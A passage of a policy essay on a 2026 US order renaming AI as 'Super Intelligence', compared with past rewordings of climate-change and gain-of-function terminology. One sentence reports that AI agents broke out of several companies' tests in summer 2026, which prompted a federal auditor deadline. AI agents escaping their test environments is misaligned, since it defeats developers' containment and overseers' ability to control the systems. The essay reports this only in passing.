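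The loss is greater in short texts, which have no room for a definition. If an agency warns that "SI could escape human control", a reader cannot tell whether it means the software agents of 2026 or a future machine beyond human ability. "General-purpose AI" is similarly ambiguous, but it doesn't lead readers to expect the most extreme case. The new name can also make ordinary software sound more formidable than it is. According to MIT Technology Review, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities. A reader who knew only the older meaning could imagine something far more capable than what the agency asked for.

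Historical records are also becoming harder to interpret. The White House's fact sheet refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", though neither used that name at the time. A historian who searched federal documents for "super intelligence" to learn when officials began to worry about it would find a sudden rise in the term's use in late 2026, mostly because it had replaced "AI".

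### Uneven compliance

Giella thinks officials have mostly complied, but both terms still appear on the websites of major agencies. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a website whose menu still included "Lead the World in AI". Inside the Suits checked the same government pages several times over the following month and recorded how the wording changed.

Two years before the order, NASA had moved in the opposite direction, from "artificial super intelligence" to "generative AI". By November 2026, NASA had renamed its basic explainer on AI, first published in May 2024, to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) and added a notice that it was updating its communications to follow the order.

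| Body | What it wrote | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| White House website | "Lead the World in AI" on October 5; "Lead the World in SI" by October 29, with one "AI.Gov" link left over | Inside the Suits |
| AI.gov | "AI" 45 times and "Super Intelligence" never on October 2; no "AI" at all by October 29, under the title "SI.gov" | Inside the Suits |
| Pentagon | Announced Project Meridian in the old terms a day after the order | Newsroom America |
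| National Institutes of Health | A banner warning visitors that they may see both terms | Newsroom America |
| Health and Human Services | No sign of the new term in recent press releases as of early November | Newsroom America |
| State Department | "Super Intelligence" in the description of its Pax Silica supply-chain initiative, then "AI" four times on the same page | Giella |
| Energy Department | Awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", with "AI" in half of the 12 listed projects | Giella |

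Much of this is ordinary delay. An agency can't easily rename a research project whose acronym includes "AI", and the order exempts old documents. The State Department gave its staff more detailed instructions in an internal cable. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on October 20 that the rule covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles but preserves legal language and historical records. American diplomats therefore have to say "SI" to foreign officials who say "AI", sometimes while discussing texts that use "AI".

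Senior officials have slipped too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview four days after the order. Others have been more careful. On November 13, when every flight in the country was grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether the failure might be related to AI. Mullin reminded the reporter that "we call it 'SI' around here", then said he could not rule anything out. Hendrix, who described the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026), thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

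### Resistance in California and Congress

California Governor Gavin Newsom responded within a day. His executive order of September 30 directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The two orders don't conflict legally, since each applies only to its own government's officials. But California regulates many of the leading developers, and a company there may now have to use "AI" in its reports to the state and "SI" in discussions with the federal government.

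Dickey, a privacy lawyer, was concerned about a practical problem that federal documents, state laws, contracts and company policies may use two names for the same systems in some settings but not all. Wiley raised a similar concern about international technical standards, which still refer to AI. A company can manage this by stating in its own policies that the terms are equivalent, but that could stop being true if Congress adopted a new definition of SI.

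Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objected on different grounds. In a post on December 1, he guaranteed that, starting in 2027, Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence unless it meant a frontier language model that was "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". This would restore the distinction that the order removed. One member can't promise this on behalf of Congress, but recent bills support his prediction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include the Republican Celeste Maloy, so Democrats are not the only ones still using "AI".

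### The companies and the loyalty test

Some executives adopted the new term almost at once, though the order didn't require them to. Inside the Suits recorded that on September 30 the computer maker Michael Dell was advertising "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was "acing accounting tests".

In early October, Trump said that people who still used the term "artificial intelligence" were "the enemy". On October 27, he criticized the *Wall Street Journal* for not using "Super Intelligence" and wrote that "we will be officially BANNING" the old term in all relevant documents "and everything else". Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, called the new term a "litmus test of fealty" and argued that technology executives have little choice but to use it, because a president who feels slighted could hurt their companies and shareholders.

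Siegler's explanation fits Trump's posts well, but Dell and Musk had switched before Trump began talking about enemies. They may have anticipated the pressure, or they may have liked the word. It makes their products sound more capable, and companies had used "superintelligence" in their marketing before a president asked them to. The pressure is easier to see inside the government, where an official who says "AI" is going against a presidential instruction.

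Other critics object to the word itself. David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Obama, argued in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (Litt, 2026) that the shared language already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice. "Artificial" reminds people that a company built the system and made choices about it, and the order removes that reminder. This criticism could appeal both to people who think AI is overrated, because they would dislike the exaggeration, and to people who fear superintelligence, because they would dislike losing a precise term for a real danger.

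In an essay that ChinaTechNews summarizes, the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao complained that a new name does nothing about AI's failure so far to raise productivity much outside the technology sector. That is true, but the administration never claimed that the new name would raise productivity.

The order's timing also raised the suspicion that it was meant to counter calls for restraint. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, "super" was an odd choice, since the people calling for restraint were already using "superintelligence" as a warning. Trump had also complained about the word "artificial" more than a year before the order, so the calls for restraint cannot be the whole explanation.

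### Whether the strong word made the subject easier to raise

Before 2026, an official who spoke of superintelligence risked sounding like a crank. Rishi Sunak hedged the word heavily in 2023 and was still nicknamed "Dr Doom". Since the order, American officials have had to use the word, and it no longer signals alarmism because it appears on the Energy Department's grant announcements. This could have made the original concern easier to voice.

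Trump's remarks offer a little support. On December 4, after praising the new term, he added, "Sometimes it might be too super", and said "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The joke depends on the word "super", and it led him to a worry that "AI" would not have suggested so readily. In an interview broadcast on November 8, he had also said that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind.

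The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, is a more substantial case. According to Inside the Suits, he put four officials in charge, who together oversee the intelligence agencies, consumer protection and competition, military research, and the federal workforce. Giella names Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, as its leader and credits the Force with new guidance on AI compliance, but the guidance she links to comes from a Justice Department task force with a similar name. According to Hashim and colleagues, by December 4 the Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This goes further than the 2025 AI Action Plan, which required no outside checks on developers.

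The new vocabulary probably had little to do with officials wanting auditors. They had a much stronger reason, because AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests that summer. The deadline applies to "frontier" developers, so the Force still needed that older term to distinguish the companies it was worried about from those making simpler AI, such as spam filters.

The US-China talks are even weaker evidence. The two governments agreed to what Axios called a "super intelligence" dialogue on September 26, four days after Trump's UN speech and three days before the order. American and Chinese officials had already met in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, without using the new name, and China still called the subject AI after the Shenzhen meeting in November. Because the American definition of super intelligence covers all AI, the talks could fit the name even if they only dealt with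 chatbots and export rules.

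## An earlier case: climate change in government language

Governments have reworded concerns about climate change for much longer than concerns about AI, so the outcomes of some of the policies are known. Politicians who opposed action chose milder words, while those who wanted action often reframed the problem as one of jobs, energy supplies or military readiness. Both groups said less about the warming itself.

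### Frank Luntz's milder term

The best-known euphemism in climate politics is "climate change". In a memo usually dated to 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to use it instead of "global warming". The Conversation's *We need to talk about how we talk about climate change* quotes him as saying that "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations", while "climate change" suggested "a more controllable and less emotional challenge". Luntz relied on focus groups, and researchers have since tested the difference between the two terms in survey experiments. He also told Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty, while warning, in a passage reproduced in Skeptical Science's *Climate Change*, that the debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed".

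President George W. Bush used "global warming" often in his speeches in 2001 and hardly at all in 2002, according to CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. The timing suggests that the memo had an effect, but Luntz denied ever working for the Bush administration. In Frontline's 2006 interview *Frank Luntz*, he said that he had written most of the memo in 1997 and 1998. He still thought it was "a great memo" but would no longer include the passage on uncertainty.

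The switch to "climate change" itself lost little information, because scientists already used the term. The United Nations set up its Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

### Florida and the Agriculture Department

Officials later came to avoid the milder term. In an investigation published in the Miami Herald in March 2015, former employees and others said Florida's Department of Environmental Protection had ordered officials not to use "climate change" or "global warming" in any official communication, including reports and emails. Governor Rick Scott denied it. Nobody produced a written order, but SEJ's *As Gov. Scott Denies "Climate" Ban, Order Reported at Other Agencies* (2015) noted that employees elsewhere in the state government then described the same unofficial rule.

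A similar ban on "sea-level rise" seemed to have ended by then. The state could pay for some effects of climate change without naming the cause. WLRN reported that Scott had proposed $106 million to deal with rising seas, including money for sewage treatment in the Florida Keys and beach restoration.

In 2017 the Guardian reported on emails it had obtained from a conservation service in the US Department of Agriculture, and Mother Jones republished the report as *War on Science* (2017). The service's director of soil health, Bianca Moebius-Clune, had sent colleagues a list of terms to avoid. Common Dreams' *Emails Show USDA Staff Told to 'Avoid' Term 'Climate Change' Under Trump* (2017) reproduces some of the replacements, including "weather extremes" for "climate change". In HuffPost's *USDA Says They Never Told Staff To Use ‘Weather Extremes’*, the service said that neither the department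 nor the administration had directed it to change its language. That may be true. Moebius-Clune wrote in February, before the Senate had confirmed the new agriculture secretary, so she could have been guessing what her future superiors wanted.

Inside Climate News' *USDA Staff Were Coached Not to Say ‘Climate Change,’ Emails Show* asked whether such changes were merely cosmetic, which depends on the term. Moebius-Clune suggested "build soil organic matter" in place of "reduce greenhouse gases", and a farmer who does so stores carbon whatever the stated reason. Replacing "climate change" with "weather extremes" leaves out more, because the new term omits both the cause and the trend. Someone preparing only for bad weather could rely on past records, which don't cover the conditions to expect from climate change.

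### Websites after 2016

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that monitors federal websites, measured the change in vocabulary. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) compared 8,813 pages that the Internet Archive had saved in the first halves of 2016 and 2020, and found that use of "climate change" fell by 38 percent. *Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) releases new report* (Sunlight Foundation, 2019) reported an earlier count by the group, in which mentions fell from 6,552 to 4,912 by 2018.

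Nost and colleagues then looked at the 186 pages that had used both "climate change" and "resilience" in 2016. On about 40 of them, mentions of "climate change" fell and mentions of "resilience" rose, as one would expect if officials were replacing the first term with the second. But more pages, 89, lost mentions of both, often because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken the whole page down.

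Some removals had practical consequences. More than two years before repealing the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule on power plant emissions, the EPA redirected its website on the rule to a single page about "energy independence". As a result, people who wanted to comment on the repeal could not read the agency's explanation of what they would lose.

The figures cover only government pages that the researchers expected to matter, and they leave out pages created after 2016. The researchers also found that use of "climate change" fell most consistently at cabinet-level agencies, whose heads the president can dismiss, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used the phrase more. Some of the rewording came before any order. After the 2016 election but before Trump took office, EPA staff renamed a program for water companies from "Climate Ready Water Utilities" to "Creating Resilient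 Water Utilities".

Removals resumed in 2025. On January 27, a Pentagon official who worked for the Installation Resilience Program emailed a colleague, asking them to take climate.mil down "for now". The email was released as the Department of Defense's *Climate.mil Website Removal*.

### What grant counts can show

Scientists who want federal money have also changed their wording. The number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants with "climate change" in the public summary fell by 40 percent in 2017, according to WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts*. The decline after Trump's return was steeper. Grist counted 889 NSF grants with the phrase in their titles or abstracts in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83 percent, although Grist reported it as 77 percent.

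This drop has three possible explanations: the foundation made fewer grants of every kind, it approved fewer on climate, or applicants described the same research differently. The overall decline in grants explains only a small part. Feedbagel's *NSF Awards Plummet to Historic Lows* reports that the foundation made about 8,650 awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985. The phrase therefore appeared in about 1.7 percent of them. At that rate, the foundation would have had to make some 52,000 awards in 2023 for 889 to contain the phrase, several times what it makes in a normal year.

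Word counts cannot separate the other two reasons, and there is evidence for both. Eos reported that the foundation's political reviews expanded to climate research in spring 2025. Meanwhile, "extreme weather" became more common in grant summaries. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" in proposals, and that grants that "say everything but 'climate change'" get through.

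Following the same projects over time would be more informative. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study that did this for 1,967 NIH grants, comparing each one's wording in 2024 and 2025. The study tracked a long list of politically sensitive words, and "climate change" was only one of them, so it can't answer the question for climate research. Among all new NIH grants, use of these words fell most sharply between October and November 2024, again before Trump took office.

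### A climate bill sold as clean energy

In February 2009 President Obama asked Congress to cap carbon pollution and openly gave climate change as a reason, as the Center for Public Integrity's *The climate change lobby explosion* (2009) recorded. Within weeks, the White House told environmental groups at a private meeting to promote clean energy jobs instead of talking about climate change, according to a Guardian account relayed in Common Dreams' *Obama's First Rule About Climate Change* (2012). It based this advice on polls and focus groups. A participant quoted in SEJ's *Is David Axelrod Responsible for Climate Change Inaction?* (2012) said that most of the groups agreed. The activist Bill McKibben objected that people would not make big changes unless someone explained why they were necessary.

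The bill that followed, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, was officially described as a way to "create clean energy jobs, achieve energy independence, reduce global warming pollution", in that order. In June The Washington Times (2009) reported that a Democratic pollster had advised the party in a memo to play down global warming and stop saying "cap-and-trade", the bill's main mechanism.

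The reframing affected the campaign for the bill more than the bill itself. The bill would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions, reaching 83 percent below 2005 levels by 2050, and let companies trade permits to emit. It would have used the value of some permits to support cleaner technology and limit the cost to consumers. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it, so it provided no funding and there was no law for a later government to repeal.

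In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) examined why the campaign failed. According to Weaver's *Controversial Study Probes Reasons for Climate Bill Failure*, she put much of the blame on environmental groups for misunderstanding their opponents. Responding to her study, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argued that advertising built on vague promises such as "more jobs" had "rallied no one in particular". This criticism supports McKibben's objection. But Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) stresses a conservative media campaign against climate science and a shift among Republican voters, which might have defeated a bill under any name. The wording didn't save the bill, but there is no good evidence that it caused the defeat.

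Luntz, who had earlier supplied language to opponents of climate action, wanted to take the reframing further. The New Republic's *Frank Luntz On How To Pass A Climate Bill* reports that he told climate advocates to talk about dependence on Middle Eastern energy and jobs that could not move overseas, not melting glaciers.

### The military's "threat multiplier"

The military's reframing was more successful. In September 2006 the research organization CNA convened 11 retired generals and admirals to study climate change. Their 2007 report, summarized by the Wilson Center, called climate change a "threat multiplier" for instability in volatile regions. Sherri Goodman, who led the project, coined the term. Military readers already knew "force multiplier", a phrase for anything that makes troops more effective, as BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care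 About Climate* explains. The new term also let people link climate change to conflict without implying that climate alone causes wars, according to *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (Busby, 2020).

The phrase "threat multiplier" gave officers a professional reason to use the words "climate change", whereas "clean energy" replaced them. Scott's *Promise and Peril* describes how the Pentagon adopted the idea in its main strategy review in 2014. Senior defense officials continued to treat climate change as a threat multiplier during Trump's first term.

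During Donald Trump's second term, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to remove climate change from mission statements and barred them from budgeting for climate initiatives in the department's multiyear plan. In the same memo, dated March 17, 2025, and published by the Department of Defense (2025), he wrote that nothing in it should prevent the department from reducing "weather-related risks" or "improving the resilience of military installations".

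Much of the work on bases continued under that exception. The Miami Herald's *Hegseth says climate change is 'crap'*, from April 2026, and Floodlight's *What happens when the Pentagon stops planning for climate change* report what happened to particular projects.

| Work | How officials described it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding Tyndall Air Force Base after a 2018 hurricane | Resilience and readiness | Continued; due to be 70 percent complete in 2027 |
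| Master planning for bases | Climate, then extreme weather | "Climate" went from 54 uses in the guidance to none; planners must still reduce weather risks |
| Hybrid tank | Needs less fuel, runs more quietly, harder to detect | Continued, with less money for similar projects |
| Research on climate and security | Climate | 91 studies canceled |
| Cutting emissions from Navy ships | Decarbonization | Targeted for cuts |
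| Online tools for assessing climate risks to bases | Climate resilience | Removed |

The work that survived mostly protects the military from the effects of warming, while the work that was lost includes efforts to reduce emissions and research into what warming will do. An Army energy adviser from Trump's first term defended this split in Scientific American, saying the Pentagon should prepare for floods and drought but reducing emissions was not its role.

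Protecting bases is harder without studying the climate. Former Army adviser Will Rogers pointed out in Scientific American's *Hegseth Orders Elimination of Climate Defense Planning* that military buildings should last 50 years and will face a different climate by then. Engineers at Tyndall have raised new buildings to stay dry through 75 years of sea-level rise. A planner allowed to consider only "weather" has less reason to ask for such a projection and less research to base it on. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that the military had still not fully included climate projections in its designs.

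### Did substitute names last longer?

The Pentagon's record suggests they did, but the projects also differed in other ways. A flooded road keeps soldiers out of a base, so commanders have a reason to fix it whatever anyone calls the problem. Some of the work had begun years earlier. Congress had also told the military for decades to prepare for climate change, and the 2026 defense act, which Trump signed, contains measures on wildfires and water supplies.

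A case from the Agriculture Department shows the effect of the label itself somewhat more clearly. An anonymous scientist told Grist that officials had canceled every project marked "CC", for climate change. One was an effort to grow plants without soil, which had little to do with climate and had been given the label to please the Biden administration. Together with Ford's experience at the NSF, this suggests that wording can decide whether a project survives. But both are individual accounts, and many of the department's reworded projects were still waiting for money.

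Other evidence points the opposite way. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research, although the center's name does not include "climate". The United States belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change for more than three decades, including all of Trump's first term. Eos reported that the White House ordered the country's withdrawal in January 2026. Substitute terms can also become suspect. In 2025 managers at the Agriculture Department's research service told staff to avoid more than 100 terms in agreements and contracts, including "clean energy" and "climate resilience".

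Using a substitute term seems to help when officials search for forbidden words, but much less when they object to the work itself. People may also keep using the term after they no longer need it. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, switched from "climate" to "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and told Grist that he had "just stuck with that ever since". That period included four years under Biden, who wanted to hear about climate.

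### What transfers to AGI

In both fields, the parts of a concern that fit its new name have lasted better than the rest. "Resilience" covered flood walls but not emissions. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it kept chemical weapons and hacking on its list of risks but dropped "system autonomy". An official who rewords a concern about AGI should check which part the new name leaves out, because a later government may cut that part.

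The climate cases also show that officials may drop a word without being told to, because they expect it to cause trouble. If a document doesn't mention "AGI", that is therefore only weak evidence that its writers were unconcerned or that anyone had censored them.

The biggest difference from AGI is that scientists can measure climate change, with greenhouse gases in tons, temperature in degrees and sea level in inches. The 2009 bill could cap emissions precisely even though its sponsors preferred to talk about jobs, and Tyndall's engineers can build for a higher sea while their commander talks about combat. AGI has no comparable unit. When legislators write a threshold of 10^26 operations into a law, nobody can calculate how much of the original danger it covers.

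Climate scientists agreed on the basic facts. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024) recounts that in 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 papers on climate change and found none that rejected human-caused warming. An agency that deleted the phrase "climate change" was therefore hiding something well established, and outsiders knew what was missing. Experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so an official who avoids the term may simply be unsure.

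Climate damage also recurs, which gives governments repeated chances to learn. The Air Force is rebuilding Tyndall Air Force Base to a much higher standard because a hurricane did nearly $5 billion of damage there. People who fear an irreversible loss of control over AGI doubt that anyone could rebuild afterwards.

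## An earlier case: gain-of-function research and its changing definitions

Biologists who alter dangerous viruses also risk an irreversible mistake, because a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can spread around the world. The US government began restricting the riskiest of these experiments in 2014 and has changed its official term or definition four times since. These changes determined which experiments needed a review, whereas new wording in climate policy mostly changed how officials described their work.

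### Broad and narrow meanings

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism to give it a new property or strengthen an existing one. Much of this work is harmless, such as enabling bacteria to make insulin. The disputed experiments make a pathogen better at spreading or causing disease. Scientists do this partly to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 1997, for example, a natural mutation led to a deadly bird flu outbreak in Hong Kong, in which the virus passed directly from poultry to people. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found broad agreement that such experiments can be dangerous, but no agreement on the extent to which they have directly led to vaccines or treatments.

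The U.S. government used more than one definition of gain-of-function research from the start. On October 17, 2014, it described gain-of-function studies as "research that improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease" (U.S. Government, 2014). A month later, its list of frequently asked questions applied the term to "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity" (U.S. Government, 2014). The second definition is much wider and does not mention disease.

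In 2016 a federal advisory board proposed a separate name, "gain-of-function research of concern", for the few experiments that might produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The meaning of that phrase has since widened too. GAO uses it for any research that adds, strengthens or removes a trait in a microorganism in a way that could raise the risk of illness or death.

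### The 2014 pause

A series of safety incidents at government laboratories prompted the first restriction, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The government stopped new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route. Scientists could still study natural strains of these viruses unless the tests were likely to have either effect.

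The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had funded ten of them as exceptions. The government asked scientists who already had their money to stop, but did not require it.

Officials could apply this wording fairly easily because it named only three groups of viruses and two properties. The U.S. Government expected that its advisers might suggest adding other pathogens. It planned to adopt a permanent policy in less than a year but took more than three years.

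### Three reviews under the 2017 framework

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, ended the pause and began using a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains that a potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to be highly transmissible and virulent, and capable of causing significant illness or death. It counts as "enhanced" if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent.

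The framework did not list specific viruses, so it could apply to any pathogen, but the danger had to be much greater than under the pause. An experiment that made a mild virus somewhat worse would not qualify. The framework also exempted natural strains, disease surveillance and work on producing vaccines.

The decision had two stages. A funding agency such as NIH first judged whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The agency then referred only the proposals that met this description to a review group at HHS, which made a nonbinding recommendation.

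The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that HHS had reviewed only three proposals since 2017, all referred by NIH. GAO published that count in January 2023, so HHS had averaged fewer than one review a year under the framework.

The framework's designers meant it for rare cases, so a small number of reviews doesn't prove that it missed dangerous projects. But outsiders had no way to check. The agency considering whether to fund a project also decided, without a written standard, whether anyone else would review it. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists GAO's recommendations that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public more about the reviews. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out either recommendation.

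A deeper weakness of the test was that experiments are often meant to find out whether an altered virus can infect people. If reviewers need evidence that it can before they look at a proposal, they may never see the experiments whose results are hardest to predict.

### Senator Paul and Anthony Fauci

For years, NIH gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that used some of the money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2021 Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the grants, told Senator Rand Paul at a hearing that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. Two months later, Paul accused him of lying to Congress. Fauci replied that qualified staff had reviewed the work and judged that it was not gain-of-function.

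They were using different definitions. The researchers had altered bat coronaviruses to study whether related viruses might infect people. That October, NIH told Congress that mice given one altered virus had become sicker than mice given the original. The work met the government's November 2014 definition of gain-of-function research. NIH reasoned that it was not research on an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen under the 2017 framework, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans.

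Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, acknowledged both meanings before a House subcommittee in May 2024. When a member asked whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, he said it depended on the definition: "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did." He added that many laboratories do such research and that nobody regulates it because it is harmless. ABC7 San Francisco's *Dr. Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Fauci has also stressed that he meant the narrower category of risky experiments.

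Both men could therefore claim to be accurate, but Fauci's original answer was misleading. The 2017 framework defines "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", not "gain of function", so he was using an ordinary scientific phrase as if it had the scope of a different legal term. A listener could not have known that from his answer. He could have said that NIH had paid for experiments on altered bat viruses and that its staff had decided they didn't need special review. That would have served NIH's case just as well and been much harder to attack.

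Paul's definition has the opposite problem. A broader definition of gain-of-function research makes it easier to prove that NIH funded some, but it also makes the proof matter less. Such funding doesn't show that the research caused the pandemic. Fauci has said it would be "molecularly impossible" for the viruses in those experiments to have become the one that causes COVID-19. Many scientists think the COVID-19 virus came from animals, and a Republican-led subcommittee that investigated the question in 2024 found no evidence linking Fauci to wrongdoing.

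The HHS inspector general reported in January 2023 that NIH had not referred EcoHealth's research to the department for review, but had added a special condition to the grant. EcoHealth had to stop and notify NIH if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH's staff evidently saw some risk in a project that fell just outside the narrow category, but the framework gave them no option between a full departmental review and none at all.

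### How much the definition cost

A narrow definition made the system workable, because NIH receives tens of thousands of grant applications a year and a small group of reviewers can examine three proposals far more closely than thousands. It caused problems when officials had to answer a public question about work outside the definition. "We did not fund gain-of-function research" had a precise meaning inside NIH, but to everyone else it sounded like a denial that the experiments had happened. Tabak answered yes three years later without changing NIH's account of the experiments, but critics could present his testimony as a confession.

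The dispute continued in 2026. Before a hearing on July 29, Paul published more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary and said they did not match his public statements. At the hearing, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination and declined to answer more than 100 times. *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) reports that the committee then voted 8–7 along party lines to advance a contempt resolution.

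The definition was only partly to blame for this anger and distrust. Many of Fauci's critics were already angry about mask mandates and other pandemic policies. Some of the distrust had a more direct cause. *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy* (Etzel, 2026) reports that David Morens, Fauci's former senior adviser, admitted in August 2026 to conspiring to defraud the United States. Better wording in 2017 would not have prevented any of that, but it would have taken away one of Paul's best arguments.

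More openness might have helped as much as a better definition. GAO found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and how it manages the risks, but doesn't share this information more widely. If NIH had also published its reasons for leaving a project out of the 2017 framework, Congress could have argued about the decision instead of the meaning of a phrase.

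### From categories to a ban

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that tried to close some of the gaps. Category 1 covered research on a long list of dangerous agents and toxins that someone could misuse. Researchers' institutions and funding agencies would oversee this work. Category 2 covered work expected to produce or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, and also required a department-level review. A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent to qualify, since causing moderate disease was enough. The policy defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood".

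The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace it within 120 days. The order brought back the older term as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspended federal funding for such work in the meantime. The suspension stopped forty projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Scientists quoted in the article questioned the choice because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

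The replacement policy took more than 14 months. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bars federal money for work that seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

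*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. That is true of the older rules on research that people could misuse, but the 2017 framework had no list either. A 2012 policy contained almost the same seven outcomes, but it applied them to only 15 agents and toxins and required a review, not a ban. The new policy applies them to any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food. This definition of "biological agent" includes bread mold, but most work on bread mold remains legal because the ban applies only when the consequences would be serious.

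| Version | What it covered | Who decided | Known count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Strengthening influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Funding agencies, whose heads could make exceptions | 21 projects halted, ten later funded |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Funding agency, then an HHS group with an advisory role | Three reviewed by January 2023 |
| 2024 policy | Category 1, listed agents and toxins; Category 2, enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Researcher and institution, then the agency; the department for Category 2 | Trump ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect |
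| 2025 order | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agencies | 40 projects paused |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes in any harmful biological agent | Researcher and institution, then a single review board and the agency | Reviews await guidance |

The new policy fixes one weakness of the 2017 framework, because the funding agency no longer screens proposals alone. Researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and a single government-wide board reviews the borderline proposals that agencies want to fund. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers state that their work does not qualify. The policy calls the board independent, although the funding agencies set it up and officials can sit on it.

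The line between banned and borderline work is much less clear. Research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes is illegal to fund, while research that "could potentially" lead to one is allowed after review. The policy defines significant negative consequences partly as "a substantially negative outcome", which adds little, though it gives a surge of hospital patients as an example. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules worried about the vague wording. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be either too lenient or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

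The penalties give researchers a reason to be overcautious. A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if the result was unexpected. Many researchers will probably report ordinary work as potentially dangerous to protect themselves, and the board could then face the workload that the narrow 2017 definition had avoided.

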